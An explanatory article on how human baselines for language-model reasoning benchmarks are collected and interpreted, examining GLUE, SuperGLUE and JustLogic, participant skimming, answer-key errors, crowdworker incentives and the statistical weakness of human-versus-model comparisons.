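# Human baselines in reasoning benchmarks for language models: skimming participants, human averages and human ceilings

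## What is a human baseline, and what is it used for?

A human baseline is the score people get on a benchmark, which researchers use as a reference for the scores of AI models. A benchmark is a standard test. *More than Marketing?* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses the term in a common sense, for a dataset combined with a metric, which together represent a task or ability and which a research community uses to compare methods. Benchmarking came from computer hardware, where buyers wanted a fair way to compare machines. It reached language technology in the 1980s, when the US defence research agency DARPA paid for a standard evaluation of speech-to-text systems. Today benchmarks mainly test language models, the programs behind chatbots, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it.

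A reasoning benchmark consists of questions that should take inference rather than recall. Here is a short deductive one, slightly simplified from an example that Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give in *JustLogic*:

- Either relics are artifacts or dogs can bark.
- If relics are artifacts, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.
- If dogs can bark, then fertilizers contain phosphorus.

Statement: fertilizers contain phosphorus. Is the statement true, false or uncertain?

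The answer is "true" because the opening premise leaves two cases and the statement follows in both. If the statement were that fertilizers contain no phosphorus, the answer would be "false". If it were "Relics are artifacts", the answer would be "uncertain", because the premises neither prove nor disprove it. The person or model answering has to accept the premises and use nothing else, so outside knowledge about fertilizer is irrelevant.

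The chance level is the accuracy expected from random guessing, which is one third when each question has three answer options. A score means little without it, because 50% is a weak result with three options and no better than guessing with two. The human average is the mean accuracy of the people tested. They are often crowdworkers, who do short tasks for pay through an online platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific. Some researchers also report a "human ceiling", a figure meant to represent the best that people can do, but they compute it in incompatible ways.

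### Three uses for one number

Hardy and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners in research, product development and policy, and found that they used benchmark scores mostly to compare models with one another. A human baseline adds a comparison with people, which researchers use for three different purposes.

The most modest use of a human baseline is to show that people can solve the questions at all. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted tasks that are easy for people but hard for leading models, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Four people who had neither written nor reviewed the question tried each of 315 "seed" questions, using only pen and paper or a blank scratchpad. The researchers removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved, then audited the rest for ambiguous wording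 and wrong official answers. Individual accuracy was 80.3% on the original 315 questions and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. The higher figure is partly a product of the filter, because if at least three of the four people solved each remaining question, the human score on the finished benchmark could not have been below 75%.

Researchers also use the human score as a unit of measurement. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) charts the best model's result each year as a percentage of the human baseline, so that 105% means 5% better than the people tested. This conveniently puts image recognition, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions on one axis, but any error in the human score distorts the ratio. A model that scores 84 where people scored 80 is plotted at 105%, but if more careful participants would have scored 88, it should be at 95%. The ratio also doesn't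 correct for guessing. On a three-option test with a human baseline of 80%, blind guessing is plotted at 42% of human performance.

The most ambitious use of a human baseline is to support a claim that a model is "human-level" or "superhuman". OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, for instance, reported a 75.0% success rate on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a desktop computer, and described this as surpassing human performance at 72.4%. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses "superhuman" to mean a score above the average human accuracy on the same questions, a much weaker sense than the word has in chess. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, point out that IBM's Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov, whereas language researchers often estimate their human baseline "naively or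 vaguely" and treat it as a fixed level that systems need to beat.

### Why a superhuman claim needs more evidence than a solvability check

A question is shown to be solvable if a few people solve it, even if those people aren't typical of anybody. If some of them were tired or careless, the worst outcome is that the researchers discard a good question. Lucky guesses are a real but manageable worry. If four people guess blindly on a three-option question, three or more of them will be right one time in nine. Lucky guesses are much less likely on a question with an open answer, like the one about the mugs.

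Anything that lowers the human score makes it easier to claim that a model beats people. Participants may skim, misunderstand the instructions or lose interest because the pay is poor. The official answer may be wrong, so a person who reasons correctly loses the point. People and models may also have answered different questions, or the same questions under different conditions. The human baseline also depends on who took the test and how many people did.

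The same flaw can therefore invalidate one use of a baseline without affecting another. If participants barely read the premises but still get most answers right, the baseline still shows that people can solve the questions. It can't support a claim of superhuman reasoning, because the model outscored people who were not reasoning.

*Humanity's First Exam* used human raters to check that its questions were easy enough, but their score could easily be reused to compare models with people. The raters scored 90.8%, while the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, which could suggest that the models are superhuman at elementary tasks. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark to show nearly the opposite, that these models are unreliable on things people find simple. When a model had to get a question and three close variants of it right on four attempts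 each, all 16 times, the average for the same five models fell to 85.8%. There is no comparable human figure, because the human data consist of four people's answers to each seed question, which are enough to check that the questions are easy.

### The GLUE baseline

Human scores came into language-model research dataset by dataset, and each had its own recipe. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, the researchers collected at least three answers per question from paid workers, counted one of them as the human prediction and graded it against the others, as Declerck and colleagues recount. The first systematic effort across a whole suite of tasks that mattered to the field was for GLUE, a collection of nine language-understanding tasks on which the best score had climbed from 70.0 to 83.9 in about a year. Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, wanted to know how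 much room was left. (The Muppets are the models, BERT and BigBird.)

The researchers hired crowdworkers through a platform called Hybrid. For each task, workers read short instructions and labelled 20 practice examples, and they could click a button to see the correct answers. Those who got less than 65% right could not continue. The researchers set this bar low on purpose, and it could not have filtered workers effectively anyway, because the platform had no way to stop them from changing their answers after looking at the key. The main test used 500 randomly chosen questions per task, or 145 for the smallest one. Five workers labelled each question, and on nearly all the tasks the label that most of them chose became the human answer. They were paid about $17 an hour on average for this work.

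The resulting human score was 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model, and people were clearly ahead on six of the nine tasks. The score averages the results from all nine tasks, some of which are accuracies and others correlations or similar measures, so it does not mean that people got 87.1% of the questions right.

It also isn't a human average in the sense defined above, because it is based on majority votes. If five people each have an 80% chance of getting a yes/no question right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right 94% of the time. Real people tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the gain smaller, but the majority is still usually more accurate than an individual voter.

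Other features of the design pulled the score down. On one task, deciding whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, the models beat the workers by more than 12 points, but the models had trained on 364,000 examples, while the workers had seen only 20 and some brief instructions. On another, judging whether sentences are grammatical, the crowdworkers scored 66.4, compared with 71.3 for linguistics PhD students in an earlier study. Nangia and Bowman therefore called their figure a conservative estimate. It measures how well five lightly trained crowdworkers do when they vote, which is useful to know but not an obvious definition of human performance.

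Models passed the human score on GLUE within about six weeks. Nangia and Bowman dated their comparison May 24, 2019, and by early July the best GLUE score was 88.4, according to *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced a harder replacement. Nangia and Bowman were both on the SuperGLUE team. While selecting tasks, the team tested people as well as a model, and dropped candidates that were too hard for people without extensive training. They also plotted the history of GLUE scores on a chart where human performance equals 1.0.

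In January 2021, *DeBERTa* reported that its model had surpassed human performance on SuperGLUE for the first time, scoring 89.9 against 89.8, while a combination of several models reached 90.3. Microsoft announced the result under a similar headline. The 0.1-point lead is very thin. SuperGLUE's overall score is the plain mean of eight task scores, and on several of those tasks the human figure rests on only 100 questions. One more correct human answer on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, would have raised the human score by a full point on that task and by an eighth of a point overall, which is more than the model's lead.

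Declerck and colleagues found deeper problems when they checked SuperGLUE's human scores task by task. Models had answered the full test sets, but people had answered only samples, which for BoolQ was 3% of the test set. Most tasks used majority votes, but one averaged individual annotators' scores. Hourly pay ranged from $3.60 on one task to $23.75 on others, and was unknown for one. Some official answers were plainly wrong. One BoolQ passage says that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "true". A person who reads the passage properly is marked wrong, while a model trained on thousands of similar items may pick up patterns in the data that lead it to the official answer.

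Declerck and colleagues conclude that such factors limit the human scores while helping the systems. That is probably right for low pay and faulty answer keys, but two other choices raised the human scores. For six of the ten tasks they reviewed (eight scored tasks and two diagnostic sets), SuperGLUE used only workers who had performed at or above the median in training, and then had five of them vote on each answer. It is hard to tell whether the overall human score is too high or too low, so a margin of a tenth of a point is too small to show whether people or systems did better.

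### How common are human baselines?

Most benchmark papers have no human baseline. In a large sample of papers, *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) counted 146 that presented one and 305 that did not. The sample was drawn from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences: ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS in machine learning, from 2018 to 2024, and ACL, NAACL and EMNLP in language processing, from 2020 to 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" reduced these to 2,189. A language model, GPT-4o mini, screened those down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then settled on 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

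The two counts add up to 451, six more than the number of papers. The share given in the main text, 32.4%, matches that larger total; dividing by 445 would give 32.8%. Disagreement between reviewers is a much larger source of error. When two reviewers independently coded a random subsample of 46 papers, they agreed on whether a paper contained a human baseline only about 80% of the time, which is a little surprising for experts. The share is therefore no more precise than "about a third."

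The sample covers benchmarks of every kind, and 18.5% of them test reasoning, so the rate for reasoning benchmarks alone could be higher or lower. It excludes tests that companies release without peer review, and everything after 2024. Human baselines may be more common among benchmarks that combine images and text. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 of these and found human baselines for 49. The reviewers of the sample recorded only whether a human baseline existed, so a vote among five trained workers and a quick test of a few colleagues would both have counted.

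## Did JustLogic's participants skim the premises?

JustLogic, the source of the question about relics and fertilizer, is one of the benchmarks with a human baseline, but the people who collected that baseline had doubts about it. Chen and colleagues, who posted the paper in January 2025 and revised it in May, report a human average of 73.0%, a "human ceiling" of 100.0%, and a score of 80.9% for the best model, DeepSeek R1. They add that actual human performance might be higher than 73.0%, because some questions come with long paragraphs and participants may have answered "by briefly scanning the paragraph" instead of deducing. They cite the "suspiciously short time" that some participants took.

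A little skimming could have changed the result. Participants gave 126 answers in all, and if ten more had been correct, the participants would have tied with DeepSeek R1.

### How the generator builds a question

A program writes JustLogic's questions by combining seven basic argument forms from propositional logic, the logic of "if", "or" and "not":

| Argument form | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
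| Modus ponens | if p then q; p | q |
| Modus tollens | if p then q; not q | not p |
| Hypothetical syllogism | if p then q; if q then r | if p then r |
| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; not p | q |
| Reductio ad absurdum | if p then q; if p then not q | not p |
| Constructive dilemma | p or q; if p then r; if q then s | r or s |
| Disjunction elimination | p or q; if p then r; if q then r | r |

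The relics question is a single disjunction elimination. For harder questions the program works backwards. It picks a random conclusion and an argument form that yields it, then takes one or more of the premises and makes each the conclusion of a further argument. It repeats this until the proof has the required number of steps, which is the proof size. Here is a question of size two, with the same structure as an illustration in the paper but simpler sentences:

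- Either fairways are lawns or doors are solids.
- If roses grow rapidly, then fairways are not lawns.
- Roses grow rapidly.

Statement: it is not true that doors are solids.

The second and third premises imply "fairways are not lawns" by modus ponens. That rules out one side of the first premise, so the other side, "doors are solids", follows by disjunctive syllogism. The statement contradicts this, so the answer is "false". The intermediate conclusion about fairways isn't given in the paragraph, so the reader has to derive it. If the statement were "doors are solids", the answer would be "true". For an "uncertain" question, the program takes a statement from outside the argument, such as "Japan is in Asia".

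The 2025 text called proof size "reasoning depth", which was a bit misleading because the steps can sit on separate branches instead of forming one long chain. Each added step lengthens the paragraph in either case, because it replaces one premise with two or three new ones. A single argument has two or three premises, so a proof of size seven needs 8 to 15.

Real JustLogic paragraphs are also much harder to read than the example. The program replaces the letters with random sentences from GenericsKB-Best, a collection of about a million simple statements, and wraps them in stock phrases, including 15 for negation alone. In one premise, the two alternatives are that "big head is another sudden death disease" found mainly in feedlot cattle and that bulbs transfer some energy. JustLogic scores 20.55 on a standard readability formula that converts sentence and word length into a US school grade,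 where grade 12 is the last year of high school.

Because the sentences are random, many conclusions are false in the real world, as intended. "Doors are solids" is true in reality, but the premises of one JustLogic question refute it, so the correct answer is "false". When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 the statements without the paragraphs, it got 33.7% right, almost exactly chance level. In the same test on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions from the Chinese civil service exam, it got 52.1%, against a chance level of 25%. A participant who wanted to avoid the reasoning in JustLogic therefore couldn't use general knowledge instead, and would have had to guess or find some pattern in the text.

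### Eighteen people, seven questions each

The main test has 1,050 questions, too many for one person to answer, so Chen and colleagues made six fixed sets of seven questions, one at each proof size. They recruited 18 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, paid them $24 an hour, and gave each set to three of them. The participants varied in education and in how well they knew propositional logic. They received instructions similar to the models' prompt.

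The one safeguard was a simple verification question. If a participant got it wrong, the researchers voided that person's later answers. This is a reasonable way to remove people who misunderstood the task, but it does much less about people who understood it and got bored partway through.

The 18 participants got 92 of 126 answers right, which gives the 73.0% average. Four people got all seven questions right, three got six, four got five, five got four, and two got three. Individual scores therefore ranged from 42.9% to 100%, but with only seven questions per person, each answer is worth 14 points and much of the range could be luck. If every participant had had a 73% chance on every question, their scores would still have had a standard deviation of about 17 points, compared with the actual 19.5. The scores don't show separate careful and careless groups, though there may well have been.

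### What changed between the versions

The 2025 version of the paper already described the recruitment, the pay and the verification question. In it, the researchers said participants answered a random subset of the questions, and they gave the two human figures without a margin of error. The current version, from November 2026, adds the fixed sets of seven questions and the individual scores.

Chen and colleagues now call the "human ceiling" the highest observed participant accuracy. It is still 100.0%, but they explain that it comes from the four people with perfect scores and doesn't estimate an upper bound on human performance. This is a big retreat from the 2025 version, whose abstract said that the best reasoning models were "significantly worse than the human ceiling" and whose results section used the gap as evidence that models had plenty of room to improve.

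The paper now gives a 95% confidence interval for the participants' average to allow for the small sample. The interval is 64.7% to 80.0% when calculated from individual answers. It is 64.3% to 81.7% when calculated by resampling whole participants, which is done because one person's answers tend to be similar. The paper now calls its comparisons between people and models indicative. In 2025 it described DeepSeek R1, which scored 80.9%, as substantially better than the average person, but that score is within the wider interval.

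The current version of the paper omits the 2025 version's remark about suspiciously short response times, without explanation. Neither version reports any response times, and the 2025 version didn't specify how many participants were fast or what a plausible time would have been. As of January 2026, the description of Chen and colleagues' code repository listed the questions, answers, argument structures and scripts, but no participant responses or times. So nobody outside the team can check the only direct evidence for skimming.

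The researchers may have deleted the claim because they couldn't document it, so the deletion isn't necessarily a retraction. The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from the participants' answers.

### Errors on short and long questions

JustLogic's participants did best on the longest questions. They got 77.8% right at proof sizes one, three and five, 55.6% at size two, 66.7% at size four, 72.2% at size six and 83.3% at size seven. The 2025 suspicion was that they skimmed long paragraphs. If they had read the short questions properly and skimmed the long ones, their accuracy should have been high at small sizes and dropped towards chance at large ones.

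The contrast with models is striking. Chen and colleagues ran DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o on groups of proof sizes, and the human answers can be grouped in the same way:

| Proof size | People | DeepSeek R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 70.4% | 90.0% | 77.3% |
| 4–5 | 72.2% | 83.3% | 63.3% |
| 6–7 | 77.8% | 68.0% | 57.3% |

DeepSeek R1 is above the human average on only part of JustLogic. It leads people by about 20 points on short proofs but trails them by about 10 points on long ones.

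These human figures are imprecise. There were only 18 answers at each size, to six different questions, so one badly worded question could lower the score by up to 17 points. The 95% interval is about 61% to 94% for the 83.3% at size seven, and about 34% to 75% for the 55.6% at size two. Comparing sizes one to three with sizes five to seven is more reliable. People scored 7 points higher on the longer questions, with a margin of error of about 16 points either way, which is compatible with a modest decline in accuracy but not a steep one.

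The flat line counts against the idea that length made people give up, but it is also a strange result for careful deduction. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time will complete a one-step proof 95% of the time but a seven-step proof only 70% of the time. A person who ignores the proof and looks for a cue in the wording would have roughly flat accuracy, because the cue is about as easy to find in a long paragraph as in a short one.

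Part of it has an explanation other than skimming. About a third of the questions have the answer "uncertain", and those have no proof to complete, whatever their nominal size.

The errors on the easy questions are perhaps more informative. At size one, the paragraph has two or three premises and the answer takes a single step of reasoning, but people still got four out of 18 wrong. Long paragraphs can't explain those errors. Some participants may have been careless from the start, struggled with the odd wording, or been unable to do modus tollens, and we can't distinguish these causes from the scores alone.

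A better test would repeat with people an experiment that Chen and colleagues ran on models. They added irrelevant premises to 350 questions without changing the proofs, and the average accuracy of six models changed by 0.3 points. If the same padding lowered people's scores, length itself would be the problem.

### A rule that only matches words

The current version identifies a shortcut that works surprisingly well. The shortcut is to search the paragraph for the statement's content and answer "uncertain" if it isn't there. If it is there, the phrases of negation determine whether the answer is "true" or "false". In the example about doors, the paragraph contains "doors are solids" and the statement is a denial, so the rule gives "false", which is correct even though the rule involves no logical deduction. The rule fails when the argument's conclusion is itself a denial. If the premises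 prove that fairways are not lawns, and the statement is "fairways are not lawns", a rule that treats denials as false will give "false" when the correct answer is "true".

The rule gets 71.8% of the test questions right using only the visible text. It gets 79.6% with access to the generator's record of which sentence is which, a higher score than seven of the ten models that Chen and colleagues tested. The human average of 73.0% is within 1.5 points of the text-only rule's score. People who deduced with moderate success would have produced the same average as people who only matched words.

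The rule works because of how the generator chooses statements. For a "true" or "false" question, the statement is the argument's conclusion or its negation, so its content must appear in the paragraph. The longest run of words shared by the statement and the paragraph averages about ten words for these questions, compared with 2.5 for "uncertain" ones.

A second pattern doesn't depend on the paragraph. Statements in "true" and "false" questions nearly always come in a stock phrase like "the claim that … holds true", but only 37.9% of "uncertain" statements do. A rule based on the statement's phrasing answers 66.4% of questions correctly. Without the paragraphs, GPT-4 scored at chance because it was answering from general knowledge and a handful of examples. The pattern shows up only after many questions, and it is hard to believe that participants found it in seven.

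Anyone can match the content, however, by noticing that a paragraph about roses and fairways never mentions Japan. This is a legitimate way to answer. If consistent premises never mention a claim, they can't prove or refute it, so "uncertain" is correct. A participant who scans the paragraph, doesn't find the statement and answers "uncertain" within seconds has solved the question. Some of the suspiciously short times could have come from answers like that.

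#### Did people follow the rule?

Chen and colleagues checked whether participants were using the rule by looking only at the questions it gets wrong. Participants scored 77.8% on those questions, higher than their 73.0% overall. The paper takes this to indicate that they weren't.

That 77.8% comes from very few answers. The paper doesn't give the number, but three people answered each question, and a sample this small can produce 77.8% only if the number of answers is a multiple of nine. Given how often the rule fails, there were most likely 27 or 36 answers, from nine or twelve questions. With that many answers, the 95% interval is roughly 60% to 90%.

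It is still decent evidence against the exact rule. Anyone who followed it would score zero on these questions by definition. If participants had followed it, they should also have done better on the questions where it works, but they did slightly worse on those, at about 71%. Even with a generous allowance for chance, the rule as stated is unlikely to have produced much more than one answer in eight.

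But people don't skim by applying that rule. It is weak at choosing between "true" and "false", and more than four in five of the questions it gets wrong have one of those answers. So the check mostly shows that participants didn't treat every denial as false. It gives little evidence about whether they scanned for the statement, answered "uncertain" when they couldn't find it, and otherwise went by a quick impression of the nearest sentence. Someone skimming that way could do fine on the questions the rule gets wrong.

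The accuracy on different kinds of question is consistent with skimming, but also with other explanations. Participants scored 67.9% on questions whose answer was "true" or "false", which implies a little over 80% on those whose answer was "uncertain". People would show this gap if they found it easier to notice that something is missing than to follow a proof. Careful reasoners would show it too if the proofs were hard for them. Every model also has a gap in the same direction, from 10.6 points for GPT-5.5 to 65.3 for GPT-4o-mini.

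### People against the models

The current version adds newer models, and the strongest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scores 88.8%. The ranking changes depending on which questions count:

| | All questions | "True" and "false" only | Where the word rule fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.0% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| People | 73.0% | 67.9% | 77.8% |
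| OpenAI o1 | 72.9% | 63.3% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51.8% | 29.0% | 43.5% |

On questions where matching words doesn't help, people move from fourth place to second. DeepSeek R1 goes from 8 points ahead of them to nearly 12 behind, and GPT-5.5's lead shrinks from 16 points to about 5. But the human figure in that column is based on about 30 answers, too few to conclude that people reason better than most of these models once the shortcut is gone.

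Even the first column needs care, because people and models didn't answer the same number of questions. OpenAI's o1 is a tenth of a point behind people, but it answered only 70 questions and got 51 right, while people got 92 out of 126. A fairer comparison would use only the 42 questions that people answered, but the model scores would then be uncertain too.

We can estimate this roughly by assuming that each model did as well on those 42 questions as on its full test. GPT-5.5's lead of 15.8 points would then be about 2.4 times its standard error, the typical size of the error from sampling. A single comparison needs a lead of about twice the standard error to pass the usual test of significance, so this lead probably isn't luck. Gemini's lead of 9.0 points and DeepSeek R1's of 7.9 would be only slightly larger than their standard errors, well short of significance.

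Judging that a gap probably isn't luck is a weaker standard than the one Chen and colleagues apply to pairs of models. On the 70 questions that both models answered, o1 scored 72.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 87.1%. That gap is nearly as wide as the one between people and GPT-5.5, but it isn't significant after they correct for the number of pairs they compared.

### How much could skimming have lowered the average?

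None of this says how well the participants would have done if they had all tried, but simple algebra gives some limits. Suppose that a share *s* of the answers were blind guesses, right one time in three, and that the remaining answers were right with probability *c*. Then

0.73 = *s*/3 + (1 − *s*)*c*

There are two unknowns and one equation, so the average can't determine either of them. It does say what each amount of guessing would imply:

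| Share of answers that were guesses | Accuracy of the other answers |
|---|---|
| 0% | 73% |
| 10% | 77% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 40% | 99% |

If 20% of the answers were guesses, people who were trying would have scored about 83%, slightly above Gemini and DeepSeek R1. If between 28% and 29% were guesses, they would have matched GPT-5.5. Guesses can't have made up much more than 40% of the answers, because the rest would then have to be more than 100% accurate.

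The individual scores make the upper part of this range less plausible, at least if the guessers guessed on every question. Someone who guesses on all seven questions gets two or fewer right 57% of the time, but nobody in the study got fewer than three. If five of the 18 participants had guessed on everything, about the 28% needed to match GPT-5.5, the chance that all five would get at least three right is 1.5%. For seven participants, or 39% of the group, it is 0.3%. If there was a lot of guessing, people probably worked on some questions and gave up on others.

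Skimming is usually better than guessing, which loosens the limit again. A participant could correctly answer "uncertain" whenever the statement is missing from the paragraph, and otherwise flip a coin between "true" and "false". They would get about two thirds of all questions right without following any argument, and half of the questions whose answer is "true" or "false". Participants scored 67.9% on those, so they can't all have done this. But if all the other answers were correct, up to 64% of the answers to those questions could have come from coin flips.

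## Why do paid participants take shortcuts?

Crowdworkers usually earn a fixed fee per task, so the faster they finish, the more they earn per hour. Suppose a researcher pays $4 for seven questions and expects them to take ten minutes. That is $24 an hour, the rate JustLogic's participants got. Someone who skims the questions in three minutes earns the same $4, which is $80 an hour. Generous pay may make people more willing to try, but they still earn more per hour by hurrying.

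Paid participants usually face no penalty for wrong answers. Researchers on MTurk can reject poor work, and a high rejection rate can shut a worker out of later tasks. But *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation* points out that academic researchers typically have to pay everyone who completes a study, whatever the quality of the answers, so a careless worker can keep a low rejection rate. In *Why you shouldn’t trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) recruited 600 MTurk participants who had each completed over 500 tasks and had an approval rate above 95%. Of these, 61% failed at least one of three basic checks for carelessness, compared with 47% of 400 participants recruited without those requirements.

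A bonus for each correct answer would make careful work worthwhile only if it were large. Suppose skimming a question takes 20 seconds and gives the right answer 67% of the time, while working through the argument takes two minutes and gives it 90% of the time. The careful approach then takes 100 more seconds and raises accuracy by 23 percentage points. For a participant who could earn $12 an hour on other tasks, those seconds are worth 33 cents, so the bonus would have to be about $1.45 per correct answer to make up for the extra time. If longer premises doubled the extra time, the bonus would have to be about $2.90.

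Few people are this calculating, and the evidence on pay is mixed. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) describes an early study in which MTurk workers filled in personality questionnaires about as consistently as people tested in person, even when paid one cent. In a later experiment with American and Indian workers, higher pay produced better data.

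Herbert Simon introduced the term "satisficing" for settling on an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. In 1991 Jon Krosnick applied the idea to surveys. In weak satisficing, people think about the question, but incompletely or with bias, and may take the first answer that seems reasonable. In strong satisficing, they pick an answer that will seem acceptable without thinking about the question. A weak satisficer on JustLogic might read all the premises but connect only two of them, while a strong one might click "uncertain" without reading any.

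Most survey questions ask for opinions or habits, so researchers can't mark the answers right or wrong. A reasoning benchmark has an answer key, and participants score much higher with some shortcuts than with others.

### What each shortcut does to the score

The table gives rough scores for someone who takes the same shortcut on every question of a test like JustLogic, with three equally common answers and the same number of questions at each proof size from one to seven.

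| Shortcut | Approximate score | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking at random | 33% | The number of answer options |
| Searching for matching words | 72% | Wrong answers that repeat the passage's wording |
| Judging by believability | 33% | Conclusions that agree with common knowledge |
| Stopping after one step | 43% | The share of one-step questions |
| Asking a chatbot | 52% to 89% | The choice of chatbot |

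Random clicking pulls the human average toward chance level. Real careless answers are less random, because many people pick the same option repeatedly or cycle through two or three, as Kay notes. This doesn't change the expected score if each option is correct equally often. But if 60% of the correct answers were "true", someone who clicked "true" every time would score 60%.

A text-only rule that matches words scores 72% on JustLogic. People would apply the rule less consistently. On a test whose wrong options borrow phrases from the passage, people who match words could score below chance.

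One shortcut is to judge a conclusion by whether it is true in the world rather than whether it follows from the premises, a tendency psychologists call belief bias. Given the premises "all flowers need water" and "roses need water", the correct answer for the statement "roses are flowers" is "uncertain", since other things need water too, but it is tempting to answer "true". In JustLogic, real-world truth is unrelated to the answer, so someone who relied on it would get about half of the "true" and "false" questions right and all the "uncertain" ones wrong, or about a third right overall. On a test like LogiQA 2.0, where GPT-4 beat chance without seeing the passages, this shortcut could raise a score.

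A more reasonable shortcut is to stop reading early. In the question about fairways and doors, the first premise is that either fairways are lawns or doors are solids. A reader who stops there will answer "uncertain", although the other two premises settle the question. Someone who solved every one-step question and answered "uncertain" to all the longer ones would score 100% at size one and 33% at each of the other six sizes, or 43% overall. JustLogic's participants showed no such drop, so this can't have been their main shortcut.

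A chatbot can raise the average above what people could honestly achieve. If people working alone have an accuracy of *h*, the chatbot has an accuracy of *m*, and people hand over a share *d* of the questions, then

measured average = (1 − *d*)*h* + *dm*

If participants who answer for themselves average 73% (*h*) and 30% of participants use a chatbot (*d*), a chatbot that scores 89% raises the overall average to 78%, while one that scores 52% lowers it to 67%. When JustLogic first appeared, chatbot use was more likely to lower the average, because a participant who pasted the questions into GPT-4o would have scored about 66%, below the human average.

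Participants distort the comparison most when they use the model being tested. The model's measured lead is then (1 − *d*)(*m* − *h*), where *d* is the share of questions they hand over, *m* is the model's score and *h* is the score of people working unaided. If they hand over 30% of the questions, a true lead of 16 points looks like 11. Skimming usually makes the model's lead look bigger. A group that contains both skimmers and chatbot users could therefore produce a plausible average that doesn't reflect how either of them performed, or how well people do when they work through the questions themselves.

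### Shortcuts in writing questions

Crowdworkers write many of the questions in reading benchmarks, and their shortcuts can make a test easier to answer by skimming. In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) asked 73 MTurk workers to write difficult four-option questions about Wikipedia passages of 50 to 250 words. They collected 1,225 questions, logged each writer's time and keystrokes, and looked for signs of low effort, such as finishing quickly, copying from the passage, listing the correct option first, or taking the answer from the first or last sentence.

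These signs are indirect, so the researchers checked them against the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among the 49 workers who took it, scores correlated moderately with the signs of low effort. Shortcuts were also widespread, with 68% of writers in the top quarter for at least one of six signs.

The resulting questions were easy to answer without reading properly. Random guessing would score 25%, but a simple model that only measured word overlap scored 42%, and a stronger model that never saw the question scored 59%. Such models did best on questions from the writers who took the most shortcuts.

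One of the researchers also answered the questions after seeing each passage for only 30 seconds, and got 80% right. That is a high score for skimming, but 30 seconds is enough to read the shortest passages in full, and a researcher on the project is not a typical reader. Still, if a crowdworker scored 80%, it would be hard to tell whether they had read carefully.

The study also found that neither passage length nor the number of questions a worker had already written predicted the signs of low effort, with average correlations no larger than 0.13. But the longest passage was only 250 words, the workers were writing questions rather than answering them, and the researchers asked them to stop after 32. Douglas and colleagues cite other research that found people become less careful as surveys get longer. Length probably matters more when it makes the whole session tedious than when it adds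 a few sentences to one item.

### How much depends on the platform?

Douglas and colleagues gave an eight-minute survey to about 500 to 600 people from each of five sources, and took no money from any of the platforms. They counted respondents as high-quality if they failed at most one of five attention checks, took at least three minutes, and met several other conditions.

| Source | High-quality respondents | Remembered the survey's video | Solved 3 × 4 |
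|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 68% | 83% | 99% |
| CloudResearch | 62% | 82% | 99% |
| Qualtrics | 53% | 75% | 98% |
| Psychology students | 53% | 73% | 92% |
| MTurk | 26% | 52% | 98% |

This doesn't show that three quarters of MTurk workers answer carelessly, because one of the other conditions was having a location that no other participant shared. Only 53% of the MTurk sample met that condition, and although a shared location may be a sign of fraud, it doesn't measure how carefully someone reads. The video question is better evidence of carelessness. Only about half of the MTurk workers could pick out the description of a 75-second video they had been shown earlier in the survey.

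CloudResearch's sample also came from MTurk, but the company had filtered the workers using its own list of approved participants and checks on their location, and the share of high-quality respondents more than doubled. The choice of workers evidently matters more than the website where they do the task, so "recruited on MTurk" is an incomplete description of a human baseline.

Kay used a simpler test, a survey with 27 pairs of contradictory statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". People who agree with one should tend to disagree with the other, and on the platforms Prolific and Connect, most pairs were clearly negatively correlated. On MTurk, 26 of the 27 pairs were positively correlated, which means that many people gave similar answers regardless of content. After Kay removed everyone who failed a basic check, two thirds of the pairs in the unrestricted sample were still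 positively correlated.

This comparison is strong evidence against MTurk as a source of survey data in 2024. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, because someone who clicks through 54 statements about their personality might enjoy a logic puzzle or find it even more annoying. The comparison shows which platforms have more careless participants, but we can't use it to estimate how many points carelessness takes off a benchmark score.

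### How often do participants use chatbots?

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers summarising abstracts had used a language model, based on their keystrokes and a classifier for machine-written text. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated around 30% among workers who got no instructions about using a model. Asking workers not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut this by about half.

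Participants' own accounts suggest something similar for written answers. According to TechRound, *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed around 800 Prolific users, and two thirds said they had never used AI to write their answers. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* lists both Prolific and MTurk as banning the practice, so the other third is a large group.

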